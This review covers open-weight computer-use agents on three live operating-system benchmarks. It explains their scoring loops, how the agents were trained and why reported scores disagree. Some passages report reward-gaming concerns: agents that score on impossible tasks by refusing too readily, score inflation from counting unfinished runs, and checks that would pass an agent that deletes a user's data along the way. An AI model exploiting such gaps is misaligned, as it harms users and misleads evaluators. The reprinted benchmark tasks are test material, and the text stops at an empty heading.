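# Open-weight agents on live operating-system benchmarks, 2024 to 2026: OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WindowsAgentArena

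## How the three benchmarks run and score an agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer or phone through its screen. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by clicking, tapping and typing in the same programs that people use. The agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Since 2024, researchers have been able to test these agents on real operating systems by giving them a set of tasks and counting how many they finish. OSWorld does this on Ubuntu (a version of Linux), AndroidWorld on an Android phone, and WindowsAgentArena on Windows 11.

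Some of the models inside these agents are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them or train them further, whatever the licence says about use. Others are closed, and their developers keep the parameters and sell access over the internet. The developer of a closed model can log what the model does, refuse certain kinds of request or withdraw the service, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this to copies running on other people's hardware.

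### The loop

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set out a procedure that the other two benchmarks broadly share. A program on the host computer first restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer run by software on a real one) from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state. A set-up script then downloads the files and opens the windows the task needs. Xie and colleagues wanted the agent to start in the middle of somebody's work because people often need help at that point.

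The model now receives the instruction and a screenshot, by default 1920 by 1080 pixels. It answers with text, which in OSWorld must be valid Python for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. For example, click(300, 540) clicks a point 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top, and hotkey('ctrl', 'c') copies. The command runs inside the virtual machine, and the model then receives a new screenshot and writes its next command. Three extra commands do nothing to the machine: the agent uses WAIT to let a step pass while something loads, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible. The run stops at DONE or FAIL, or when the agent has used up its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed per task. Xie and colleagues allowed 15; later work commonly allows 50 or 100. After the run stops, a script inspects the machine and returns a score.

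Researchers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the screenshots, defines the permitted actions, manages the history and executes the commands, and its design affects the result. In the original OSWorld experiments, the model saw only its three most recent observations and actions. Some harnesses also supply the accessibility tree, a text listing of the on-screen buttons, fields and labels that operating systems maintain for assistive software. The tree gives each element's name and position, so the model does not have to find them in the screenshot. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 5.26% on OSWorld from screenshots alone and 12.17% when Xie and colleagues added the tree.

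Although the tree helps, it can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, before filtering. Even after filtering, fitting the tree for nine screens out of ten takes about 6,000 tokens. Some programs also describe their buttons badly or not at all. Xie and colleagues therefore expected screenshots alone to be the right set-up in the long run, although it was the weakest in their own results.

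Formally, the procedure is a partially observable Markov decision process, written (S, O, A, T, R). S is the set of states the machine can be in, where a state includes every file and setting. O is the set of observations and A is the set of actions. The operating system and its programs implement the transition function T: S × A → S, which gives the next state sₜ₊₁ from state sₜ and action aₜ. The process is "partially observable" because the agent receives only an observation oₜ instead of sₜ, usually a picture of a few windows that leaves out nearly everything else on the machine. The reward R: S × A → [0, 1] is zero at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the machine has reached the goal or if the agent has output FAIL on an impossible task.

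Write rᵢ for the final reward on task i and n for the number of tasks. Then

success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

When every reward is 0 or 1, the score is the share of tasks whose final machine state passes the check. A few checks give fractional rewards for partly correct work, so the score can differ slightly from that share. One early model in the OSWorld paper scored 0.09% on a group of 101 tasks. A single finished task would have been worth 0.99%, so the whole score must have come from partial credit.

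### One task from start to check

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reprints one of OSWorld's Chrome tasks: "Enable the 'Do Not Track' feature in Chrome to enhance online privacy." When the feature is on, the browser sends websites a request not to collect browsing data. According to Google's help page *Turn "Do Not Track" on or off*, the setting is off by default, so an agent that does nothing fails the task.

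With the browser open, the model first has to click the "More" button at the top right, which is some tens of pixels across on a screen of about two million pixels. If the click lands, the next screenshot shows a menu, and the model has to select Settings, then "Privacy and security", then "Third-party cookies", then the switch itself, which may be below the visible part of the page and require scrolling. After that the model should output DONE. The task takes perhaps half a dozen actions, well within a budget of 15. A misplaced click can use up more than one action, because it may open another page, and the model then has to recognize the mistake from the next screenshot and navigate back.

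These clicks don't affect the score. Chrome stores its settings on the test machine in a file named Preferences, inside the user's profile folder, as a log in *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) shows. A script can grade this kind of task using only the stored value and the required value. OSWorld uses a getter function to extract the relevant item from the final state and an evaluator function to compare it with what the task's author specified. An agent that flipped the neighbouring switch and then output DONE would get zero, even if its written reasoning was sensible.

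Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that OSWorld does not penalise unexpected or unintended routes, so an agent that reached the right setting in a quite different way would still get full marks. If the agent switched on Do Not Track but deleted the user's bookmarks on the way, a check that reads one setting would also return 1. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their functions test whether the task is complete and do little to check for harmful extra actions, which they had found no efficient way to detect.

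Office tasks need a different sort of check because their result is a document. For most LibreOffice tasks, Xie and colleagues examine the saved file, either by comparing it with a reference copy they prepared or by inspecting particular properties. In one task, a presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." If the last two slides are A and B, the user might want A, B, A, B or A, A, B, B, but a strict comparison with one reference file accepts only one of these orders. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which lets agents call software functions directly as well as click, specifies the order in its version of the task: original A, original B, copy of A, copy of B. Even then, the agent in its example needed several attempts to put the copies in the right places.

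### OSWorld

OSWorld appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks on Ubuntu. They cover eight applications, including Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice suite, along with basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal. Of these tasks, 268 stay within one application and 101 need several. Many come from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and some keep the original wording, including typing errors ("I closed the slide pannel on the left"). OSWorld has 134 different checking functions because different tasks leave different traces. For a deleted cookie, the script reads the browser's cookie data. For an unsent email, it reads the accessibility tree of the window in which the agent composed the message. Where the right answer changes from day to day, such as a paper's citation count, the script fetches the current value from the web during grading.

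Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI reports that the median task takes six actions, while about 12% take more than 20 and 5% take more than 50. A typical task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. One of the longest, which takes 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

Thirty tasks, 8.1% of the set, are impossible by design. They ask for a feature that the program has dropped or never had, often because a real user believed it existed, and the agent earns the point by outputting FAIL. This is sensible to test, but it also rewards agents that give up easily. An agent that output FAIL at the first step of every task would score 8.1%, and Xie and colleagues saw some models gain points by refusing too readily.

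The number of tasks behind an OSWorld score varies a little. Eight tasks use Google Drive and often break when the test machine's internet address changes. XLANG, the University of Hong Kong lab that maintains the benchmark, accepts results on all 369 tasks or on the 361 that don't use Google Drive, and asks developers on its project page, *OSWorld*, to state which they used. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* uses 360, because it also drops a task that a website's bot detection had blocked. Each task is worth about 0.27 percentage points, so these differences don't change a score by much. The wording of the tasks and the checks has changed more, most of all in July 2025, when XLANG dealt with over 300 reported problems and renamed the revised benchmark OSWorld-Verified.

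### AndroidWorld

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), published a month after OSWorld by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Pixel 6 phone running Android 13. The apps are a mix of open-source and built-in ones, and none requires a login. Before each task, the harness resets the clock to 15 October 2023, 15:34 UTC, so that anything that depends on the date behaves consistently. The agent receives a screenshot and the phone's equivalent of the accessibility tree. It can tap, swipe, type and press the home and back buttons, and it has a few shortcuts, such as a function that sends a text message directly. The step limit varies by task and is usually twice the number of steps that human annotators needed.

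AndroidWorld's main novelty is that each task is a template. One asks for a calendar event, and the benchmark picks the title, description, date, hour and length at random when the run begins. To check the result whatever the values, a script usually reads the device's files, settings and app databases through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool. A new calendar event, for example, appears as a new database row. In a few cases, such as a timer that the agent must set but not start, the script reads the display instead. Some tasks combine two errands, such as writing a note and then texting its contents to someone, and award half a point for each.

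Random values make it hard for an agent to succeed by memory, but they also show how much a single score can vary. Rawles and colleagues ran one agent on the full set with three different random draws and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. A lead of a few points on AndroidWorld may therefore mean only that one agent was given easier names and dates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) observes that only the values in the instruction change systematically, while the look of the interface and the data already in the apps do not. No automatic process confirms beforehand that every random combination makes a feasible task.

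### WindowsAgentArena

*Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) brought OSWorld's design to Windows 11 in September 2024. The team, mostly from Microsoft, adapted about two thirds of the 154 tasks from OSWorld, changing file paths, commands and sometimes the instructions. They wrote the remaining third for Windows, with tasks such as adding Munich to the world clocks or turning on the night light from 7 p.m. Two tasks involve the Do Not Track setting, one in Chrome and one in Microsoft Edge.

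The WindowsAgentArena paper includes a complete task file. The instruction asks the agent to change the folder where the video player VLC stores recordings to the Desktop. A set-up section launches VLC and clicks once in the middle of the screen. The evaluator section specifies a checking function, the VLC configuration file to read, and the path that should appear there, C:\Users\Docker\Desktop. Like most checks in the benchmark, this one returns a pass or fail, and *ANCHOR* (2026), which reports results on WindowsAgentArena, describes the score simply as a binary flag. Bonatti and colleagues also allow fractional scores where quality varies by degree. For example, if the agent has to set a video frame as the desktop background, the script measures how closely the image resembles a reference.

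WindowsAgentArena was also built for speed. An operating system cannot run faster than real time the way a simulated game can, and each step may take 10 to 30 seconds when the model has to process a screenshot. Running several hundred tasks in a row can therefore take a day or more. Bonatti and colleagues spread the tasks over many virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, which cut a full run to as little as 20 minutes.

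People given the same tasks as the agents completed 72.36% of them on OSWorld, 80.0% on AndroidWorld and 74.5% on WindowsAgentArena, but conditions in the three studies were rather different.

### What a live machine adds

Many earlier tests used stored screenshots instead of a live machine. Researchers recorded people doing tasks, then showed a model each screenshot and asked what it would do next. An answer counted as right if it matched the recorded action. Such tests need few resources, can be repeated exactly, and can cover many tasks. Android in the Wild, one of the best known, has more than 30,000 tasks.

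Rawles and colleagues consider testing on stored screenshots misleading, because real tasks have more than one solution and agents can notice and correct their mistakes. In the Do Not Track task, for example, an agent could reasonably type "do not track" into the search box of Chrome's settings page. If the person in the recording had clicked through the menus instead, the test would mark that step wrong.

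Tests on stored screenshots can also overstate an agent's ability. After a wrong answer, the next screenshot puts the model back on the recorded path, so its errors don't accumulate as they do on a live machine. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and cannot recover from a mistake. On a live machine, it finishes a ten-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. An agent that can recover does better, but tests on stored screenshots can't measure how often it recovers.

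Because errors are possible in both directions, a score per step can't be converted into a rate of finished tasks. Bonatti and colleagues tested their agent, Navi, on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, where its best version got 45.2% of steps right. Multiplied over six steps, that rate implies it would finish fewer than 1% of tasks. On WindowsAgentArena, the best version of Navi finished 19.5%. The tasks and the underlying model were different, so the comparison is unreliable, but it gives an idea of how much the two measures can differ.

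During live testing, pop-ups appear, pages load slowly and websites change their layout. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet, so these tasks can become harder or impossible without anyone editing the benchmark. Some of this disruption is useful for judging whether an agent can be left with a real computer, since real computers have the same problems, but it makes a score from 2024 harder to compare with one from 2026.

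### One model or several

Each benchmark scores a whole agent, which may contain more than one model. In an end-to-end agent, a single model reads the screen, decides what to do and issues every action. A composite agent typically uses one model to plan ("click the Save button") and a second, called a grounder, to find the button in the screenshot and return its coordinates. Other composite agents have several models vote. XLANG lists composite agents on its leaderboard as "agentic frameworks", separately from single models, and notes that the planner is commonly an OpenAI GPT model.

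That habit makes composite scores hard to interpret for anyone interested in open-weight models. A team can publish a downloadable grounder, connect it to a closed planner and report a high success rate, much of which may be due to the planner. Users can't get that success rate from the grounder alone. Downloading an open-weight end-to-end agent gives them the entire model that was tested, and they need to add only a harness and enough computing power. These agents are the main subject here, with closed models and composites as the standard of comparison.

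## 2024 to early 2025: released models finish almost nothing on their own

In spring 2024, open-weight models working by themselves finished only a handful of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Xie and colleagues tested three. Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, take only text, so they worked from the accessibility tree instead of screenshots. CogAgent, a vision-language model trained on screenshots, could also use images.

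The experiments covered four kinds of input. Besides the tree, the screenshot, and the two together, Xie and colleagues tried Set-of-Mark, in which the harness draws a numbered box around each element on the screen and the model answers with a number instead of coordinates. With 15 actions allowed per task, the success rates in 2024 were:

| Input | Open-weight models | Best closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
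| Accessibility tree | Mixtral-8x7B 2.98%, Llama-3-70B 1.61% | GPT-4 12.24% |
| Screenshot | CogAgent 1.11% | Gemini-ProV 5.80% |
| Screenshot and tree | CogAgent 1.32% | GPT-4V 12.17% |
| Set-of-Mark | CogAgent 0.99% | GPT-4V 11.77% |

A score of 1.11% means about four tasks completed, and Mixtral's 2.98% means about eleven. The best system overall, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree, completed about 45. Every open-weight score in the table is below 8.1%, the score an agent would get by declaring every task impossible.

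None of the three models reached 1% on tasks that involve several applications. Mixtral did best on the 24 tasks about the operating system itself, finishing three. Most agents did better on these than on office work, probably because they could do more of the work by typing commands instead of clicking.

### What went wrong

Xie and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to agents' inability to locate things on the screen accurately and their lack of knowledge of how the applications work. More than 75% of 550 sampled failed attempts included misplaced clicks. GPT-4V often described the right steps in detail in its code comments but then clicked in the wrong place.

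Other failures came from not knowing how the software worked. One agent, asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, did not know which menu to open and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, treated double-clicking as a way to select a file, although it opens the file.

This diagnosis comes from closed models, mostly GPT-4V, and the open-weight models seem to have had problems that better aim alone would not have fixed. Set-of-Mark, which removes the need to work out coordinates, more than doubled GPT-4V's score compared with plain screenshots, but CogAgent stayed at about 1%. Mixtral and Llama had the coordinates of each element listed in the tree and still failed at least 97% of the tasks.

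### Why describing a screen is easier than operating it

A vision-language model can describe a spreadsheet in a screenshot without locating anything precisely, but to click a button it must choose a point inside an area that may be only 20 pixels high. Researchers measure this skill, called grounding, with tests such as ScreenSpot, in which a model gets a screenshot and a short instruction and must choose a point inside the correct element. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model for describing images in 2024, scored only 18.1% on ScreenSpot, according to Bai, Chen and colleagues' *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025).

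The models' training data is part of the reason. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *OS-ATLAS* that few open vision-language models had seen many screenshots in training, and that no large public collection covered desktop programs as well as websites and phones. Resolution also matters. Most models had learned from images much smaller than a modern display, and GPT-4V's success rate on plain screenshots fell when Xie and colleagues shrank them in a trial on a tenth of OSWorld's tasks.

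The answer must also be a command that the harness can execute. This was harder to learn because training datasets used different names for the same action, such as "tap" and "click", or "type" and "input". Wu and colleagues found that mixing such datasets lowered performance. They merged the names, which cut the number of action types from 17 to 10.

The agent also needs a record of what it has done during a task, because a screenshot of one settings page does not show which other pages the agent has already searched. Xie and colleagues found that a longer history helped GPT-4V when it included text descriptions of the screen. Adding more old screenshots did not help, as the model made little use of the information in them.

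Agents also have to notice and undo their mistakes, but many repeated the same failed click until the budget ran out. Xie and colleagues tested how well an agent copes when the screen layout changes. They took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did relatively well, succeeding about 51% of the time, and moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell by 60 to 80%. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window, but it failed to enlarge one that was too small to work in.

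### OS-Atlas: an open model that aims for GPT-4o

In October 2024, Wu and colleagues, led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tried to fix the aiming problem with training data. A web page's HTML already contains the label and position of most buttons and links, so a script can turn pages into training examples without hand labelling. For desktops and phones, the team had one program explore the interface while another read the accessibility tree. They collected more than 13 million elements in 2.3 million screenshots, but only about 54,000 of those screenshots showed desktops.

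Training on this collection greatly improved grounding. The 4B version of OS-Atlas, built on InternVL-2-4B, scored 70.1% on ScreenSpot, up from the base model's 4.3%. The 7B version, built on Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 82.5%, up from 42.9%.

For OSWorld, Wu and colleagues built an agent in which GPT-4o planned the task and wrote each action, and OS-Atlas replaced GPT-4o's coordinates with its own. GPT-4o alone scored 5.03%. The score rose to 11.65% with the 4B version of OS-Atlas and to 14.63% with the 7B version. This is good evidence that inaccurate coordinates were holding GPT-4o back, because the planner was the same throughout. However, the team collected its Linux screenshots inside OSWorld's own virtual machine, so OS-Atlas was trained on screens very like those in the test. That training covered finding elements, not doing the tasks.

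Even with more accurate clicking, the composite agent still failed more than 85% of all tasks. It finished about four of the 15 email tasks, up from none, but only two of the 47 spreadsheet tasks.

None of these figures is a score for OS-Atlas alone. All the OSWorld results that Wu and colleagues published use GPT-4o as the planner. They tested OS-Atlas by itself only on individual steps of recorded tasks, where the 7B version got 56.7% of steps right on a desktop collection, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o.

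The same month, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. On its own, it scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots with a 15-step budget, about the same as GPT-4o and OS-Atlas working together. With 50 steps it reached 22.0%, according to *UI-TARS* (2025), a paper on a later open-weight agent. Developers of open-weight models came to use the 14.9% score as their point of comparison.

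### Aguvis: planning without a closed model

In December 2024, Xu, Wang and colleagues from the University of Hong Kong and Salesforce presented *Aguvis*, which they called the first agent to work purely from screenshots without help from a closed model. They trained it in two stages. The model first learned to find elements on the screen, as OS-Atlas had, and then learned from recordings of whole tasks. They added written reasoning to the recorded steps so that the model would produce a short plan before each action. The model used the same set of actions on every platform.

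*Aguvis* reports results with and without GPT-4o as the planner. With GPT-4o planning, the 7B version scored 14.79% on OSWorld, almost exactly the same as OS-Atlas with the same planner. The 72B version, which did its own planning, scored only 10.26% despite being about ten times the size.

Still, 10.26% was a real advance for an open-weight model working alone. It amounts to about 38 tasks, compared with four for CogAgent earlier in the year, and is twice what GPT-4o scored alone. On tasks involving several applications, however, Aguvis-72B scored 3.60%, below GPT-4o's 5.58%. It could locate on-screen targets well enough to finish more of the short tasks, but it was no better at planning the long ones.

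### Qwen2.5-VL and its two sets of scores

Aguvis and OS-Atlas were specialist models. In January 2025, the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model whose advertised abilities included computer use. It came with example code for controlling a phone and clicking on a desktop, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted.

The training addressed several of the weaknesses that Xie and colleagues had found. Bai and colleagues trained the model to describe screenshots from phones, websites and desktops and to locate elements in them. They converted recorded tasks into one shared action format. They also showed annotators the screen before and after each recorded step and asked them to explain its purpose, so that the model would learn the reason for each action. The model gives positions in pixels of the image it receives, which Bai and colleagues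 expected to help it judge scale.

The 72B version scored 87.1% on ScreenSpot and 43.6% on ScreenSpot Pro, a harder grounding test on which its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-72B, had scored 1.6%. The newer model also finished 35% of the tasks on AndroidWorld. But Bai and colleagues reported 8.83% on OSWorld in February 2025, up from 2.42% for the predecessor. Alibaba reported 5.92% for a 32B version released that March.

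Bai and colleagues took their results on live devices as a sign that Qwen2.5-VL-72B could "function as an agent in real and dynamic environments". That is generous, since the model failed more than nine in ten OSWorld tasks. Their comparison with Claude also suggests that locating items on the screen was no longer the main obstacle. Claude scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on both grounding tests, with 83.0% on ScreenSpot and 17.1% on ScreenSpot Pro, but it completed more OSWorld tasks, at 14.9%.

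In July 2025, XLANG reran a range of models on the repaired benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's results, gives lower scores for both Qwen models:

| Model | Alibaba's figure (early 2025) | Official, 15 steps (July 2025) | Official, 100 steps (July 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.83% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.92% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

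The official result for the 72B model at 100 steps is about 14 tasks lower than Alibaba's. Neither Alibaba nor XLANG has explained the gap.

Individual repairs to the benchmark could have lowered Qwen's score, but the new version was evidently not harder for every agent. UI-TARS-72B, an open-weight agent from ByteDance, scored 24.0% at 15 steps in the rerun, slightly above the 22.7% in its developer's own tests. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the team mostly left the tasks alone and changed the checks, often to accept correct solutions that the old checks had rejected, which should raise scores.

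A low step limit can't be the reason either, since raising it from 15 to 100 improved the 72B model's score by only 0.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gained seven points going from 15 steps to 50. More steps help an agent that can detect a mistake and try something else, and Qwen2.5-VL apparently did little of that.

Chance probably explains some of the difference. XLANG ran each Qwen model only once per budget. Among agents it ran three times that July, the standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 1.4 points. Variation of that size could account for much of the 32B model's two-point gap, but probably not all of the 72B model's 3.8-point gap.

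The harness is therefore the most likely main cause. XLANG Lab wrote its own code for running Qwen2.5-VL, while Alibaba's report gives no step budget for its OSWorld figure and does not describe the harness. The two set-ups may have differed in the prompt, in how many past screenshots the model received, or in how the software translated the model's answers into clicks. Qwen2.5-VL resizes every image so that its sides are multiples of 28. Neither 1920 nor 1080 is a multiple of 28, so the harness has to convert each position back to the real screen. An error in that step would shift every click, though nothing published shows that either team made one. Alibaba may also have tuned its prompt to the benchmark more carefully than XLANG Lab did.

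XLANG complained more generally that scores developers produce themselves can be hard to compare, because some groups kept private versions of the test environment or even altered tasks to score higher. It did not accuse Alibaba of this. The official 5.0% is the better baseline for comparisons with later models, because XLANG ran many of them under the same conditions.

By either figure, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was a poor computer-use agent as released. But other teams could download it and train it further, and by October 2025 a model trained from it, the 72B model in *OpenCUA* (2025), had an official score of 45.0%.

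## 2025: agents trained on recorded computer use

Most of OpenCUA-72B's lead over its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, comes from imitation training. XLANG Lab and its partners recorded people using computers, then trained the model to predict what the person did next. ByteDance had built UI-TARS in much the same way at the start of the year.

### From a recording to a training record

A recording of someone using a computer consists of a screen video and a log of mouse and keyboard events. Researchers split it into steps, each with a screenshot, written reasoning, and the action the person took. The screenshot and action come from the recording, but people don't explain every click, so another AI model usually writes the reasoning afterwards.

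*OpenCUA* includes a complete training record for the fifth step of a task. The task is to open a document called "Destination Columns-A", look up the first word of its second paragraph on Wikipedia, and add the description to the document as a footnote. By the fifth step, the person has copied the word, "Travelers", and switched to a browser tab where the search box still contains an old search for "gpt".

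| Part of the record | Content | Does the model learn to produce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format instructions | Permitted commands and layout of the answer | No |
| Steps 1 and 2, text only | Open the document, select "Travelers" | No |
| Steps 3 and 4, with screenshots | Press Ctrl+C, click the browser tab | No |
| Task and current screenshot | The search page | No |
| Thought | Lists progress so far, notes the old search term, plans to replace it | Yes |
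| Action | Click on the search box | Yes |
| Code | pyautogui.click(x=0.157, y=0.1229) | Yes |

The two numbers in the code are fractions of the screen's width and height. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the click lands about 301 pixels from the left and 133 from the top.

Everything the model has to produce is text, including the position of the click, so the standard loss function for language models works without changes. Write c for the material in the first four rows, and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the tokens of the thought, action and code. The loss for this record is

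L(θ) = −[log p(y₁ | c) + log p(y₂ | c, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | c, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token after seeing everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model considered 90% likely adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over all the records.

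This loss doesn't measure whether a click would have worked. If the model clicks two pixels further left, still inside the search box, the digits are different and the loss goes up, although the click would have the same result on a real computer. A sensible alternative, such as typing Wikipedia's address into the browser, also counts as a mistake, as it does in tests on stored screenshots.

A bigger problem is that careful people make few mistakes. Their recordings therefore rarely include the screens that a model's own mistakes lead to, and a model trained only on them has few examples of how to recover. Much of the work on both UI-TARS and OpenCUA went into fixing this.

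### UI-TARS: one set of actions, with reasoning

*UI-TARS*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2-VL further on about 50 billion tokens. The data included labelled screenshots, pairs of screenshots with descriptions of what changed between them, and about six million illustrated software tutorials from the web.

Recordings of whole tasks were harder to get. The public collections the team used contained about 145,000 recordings from phones and 6,400 from websites, but none from desktop programs. ByteDance therefore built its own recording tool and had annotators carry out tasks on PCs. The tasks took 15 steps on average. ByteDance did not disclose how many recordings the annotators made.

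Like OS-Atlas and Aguvis, UI-TARS used a shared set of actions across platforms, so a tap on a phone and a click on a desktop both became Click(x, y). It added a few actions for desktops, such as keyboard shortcuts and right-clicks, and a few for phones, such as a long press and the back button. The agent could end a task with Finished() or ask for a person's help with CallUser(), for example when a site required a login.

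ByteDance's handling of these last two actions slightly inflates its own OSWorld scores. The team counted any run that ended in CallUser(), or that never reached Finished(), as the agent declaring the task impossible. An agent could therefore get the point for an impossible task by running out of steps. The benchmark has 30 impossible tasks, so this could have added several points to the score.

The team added reasoning to the recordings in two ways. First, it gave a vision-language model the history and the recorded action, and asked for a thought that would lead to that action. The prompt encouraged useful habits, such as dividing the task into parts and noting when each was complete. However, because the model was given the action in advance, it could write a plausible thought that had little to do with why the action was right.

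The second method avoided this by giving an early version of UI-TARS the same screens without the recorded action. The model produced several thoughts, each followed by an action, and the team kept only the thoughts that led to the recorded action.

The evidence on whether thoughts helped is mixed. With one attempt per step, UI-TARS-7B did slightly worse with thoughts than without them on three collections of recorded tasks similar to its training data. It did much better with them on AndroidWorld, for which it had no training data. The team concluded that reasoning helps most in unfamiliar situations. But AndroidWorld was also the only live test of the four, so the thoughts may instead have helped the agent deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

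### Learning from corrected errors

ByteDance trained UI-TARS to recover from mistakes by running it on hundreds of virtual PCs and having annotators find the step where an attempt went wrong. The annotators wrote one correction that gave the action the agent should have taken, and another that left the mistake in place and gave the best next step. For example, if the agent closed a page instead of bookmarking it, the second correction would be to reopen the page and try again. Only the corrected steps counted towards the loss, so the model received the mistake as context but wasn't trained to repeat it.

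A final stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), also made use of the wrong action. In a situation s, call the wrong action a and the corrected one a′. The loss is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π(a′|s) / π₀(a′|s)) − β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)))]

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to an action, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. E is the average over all pairs of actions, β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first ratio measures how much more likely the corrected action has become, and the second measures the same for the wrong action. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the first ratio increases relative to the second.

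In ByteDance's own tests with 15 steps, this stage raised the 72B model's OSWorld score from 18.8% to 22.7% and the 7B model's from 17.7% to 18.7%. The scores are averages of three runs, so the larger gain is probably real, but the smaller one could be chance.

### Which UI-TARS models anyone could download

ByteDance released the first UI-TARS in 2B, 7B and 72B sizes. The model card for *UI-TARS-72B-SFT* lists a version of each trained by imitation alone, and recommends the DPO versions of the two larger sizes. UI-TARS-72B-DPO has an official score of 27.1% at 100 steps.

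In April, ByteDance Seed (2025) announced UI-TARS-1.5 as an open-source release and reported the best results so far on seven benchmarks of screen use, but those results came from a stronger version that it did not release. The downloadable model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, officially scored 27.4% at 100 steps, about the same as January's 72B model, which is roughly ten times larger. Its two official runs varied too much (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) to show which model was better. The model card, ByteDance's *UI TARS 1.5 7B*, attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning, so the score can't be credited to imitation alone.

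In July 2025, XLANG Lab reported a score of 40.0% for "UI-TARS", but the matching entry in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard is Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, a ByteDance model available only as an online service. The UI-TARS models that people could run themselves scored about 27%.

### OpenCUA and the AgentNet recordings

ByteDance released models but not its own recordings of computer use. The OpenCUA project, from XLANG Lab, Moonshot AI and several universities, aimed to release its recording tool, data and code as well as its models. XLANG Lab made the code public on 13 August 2025 and announced the 72B model on 3 October.

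The recording tool runs in the background on an annotator's own computer and captures the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. Recordings stay on the computer until the annotator uploads them, and the annotator can review them first.

One task can produce thousands of events, so the software merges them into actions like those in the example above. A run of key presses becomes one piece of typed text, and a mouse movement followed by a click becomes just the click. The software also matches each action with a screenshot. For a click, it goes back to before the mouse started moving and takes the last frame that looked different. In a screenshot from the moment of the click, the pointer would already be over the button, and a model trained on that image could learn simply to click wherever the pointer is.

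More than 600 people contributed, including students, crowd workers and staff at annotation companies. They chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, and the team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps. The published collection, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps. About 12,000 are from Windows, 5,000 from macOS and 5,000 from Ubuntu. AgentNet took six months and about $32,000 to build, which is cheap for AI training data. The team says that none of the tasks overlap with OSWorld's.

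However, AgentNet contains only part of the models' training data. The 7B and 32B versions of OpenCUA were trained on 41,428 recordings, nearly 24,000 of them from Ubuntu. Moonshot AI made the Ubuntu recordings and agreed to release only 5,000. Other researchers can therefore study the method but can't fully reproduce the models, and the missing recordings are from Ubuntu, the operating system OSWorld uses.

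### Reasoning that points out mistakes

A model trained on about 27,000 of the recordings alone, without any reasoning, scored only 4.4% on OSWorld.

The team then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for every step. Claude first compared the screenshots before and after an action and judged whether the action was correct and necessary. If the action failed either test, Claude explained why, and the team excluded that step from the training loss. Claude then wrote a thought for each good step, based on the task, the history and any earlier mistakes. For clicks, it also received an enlarged image of the target with a red marker. Finally, it rewrote vague task descriptions to match what the person had done.

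This made imperfect recordings useful. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, but here a wrong click followed by a correction could teach the model to recover from mistakes. The method has the weakness that ByteDance had noticed, because Claude was given each action before it wrote the accompanying thought. These open-weight models also learned to imitate reasoning written by a closed model.

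One test run, in which the agent recovered from a mistake, shows what the models gained. The task was to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. At its fourth step, the agent was on the right page but missed the "Developer mode" switch and followed a link to Chrome's online store instead. There it clicked "Sign In" and reached a Google login page. It then reasoned that a local extension might not need a login, returned to the extensions page, turned on Developer mode and loaded the folder. The detour took six steps, and the agent declared the task finished at step 15.

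### What mattered in OpenCUA's own tests

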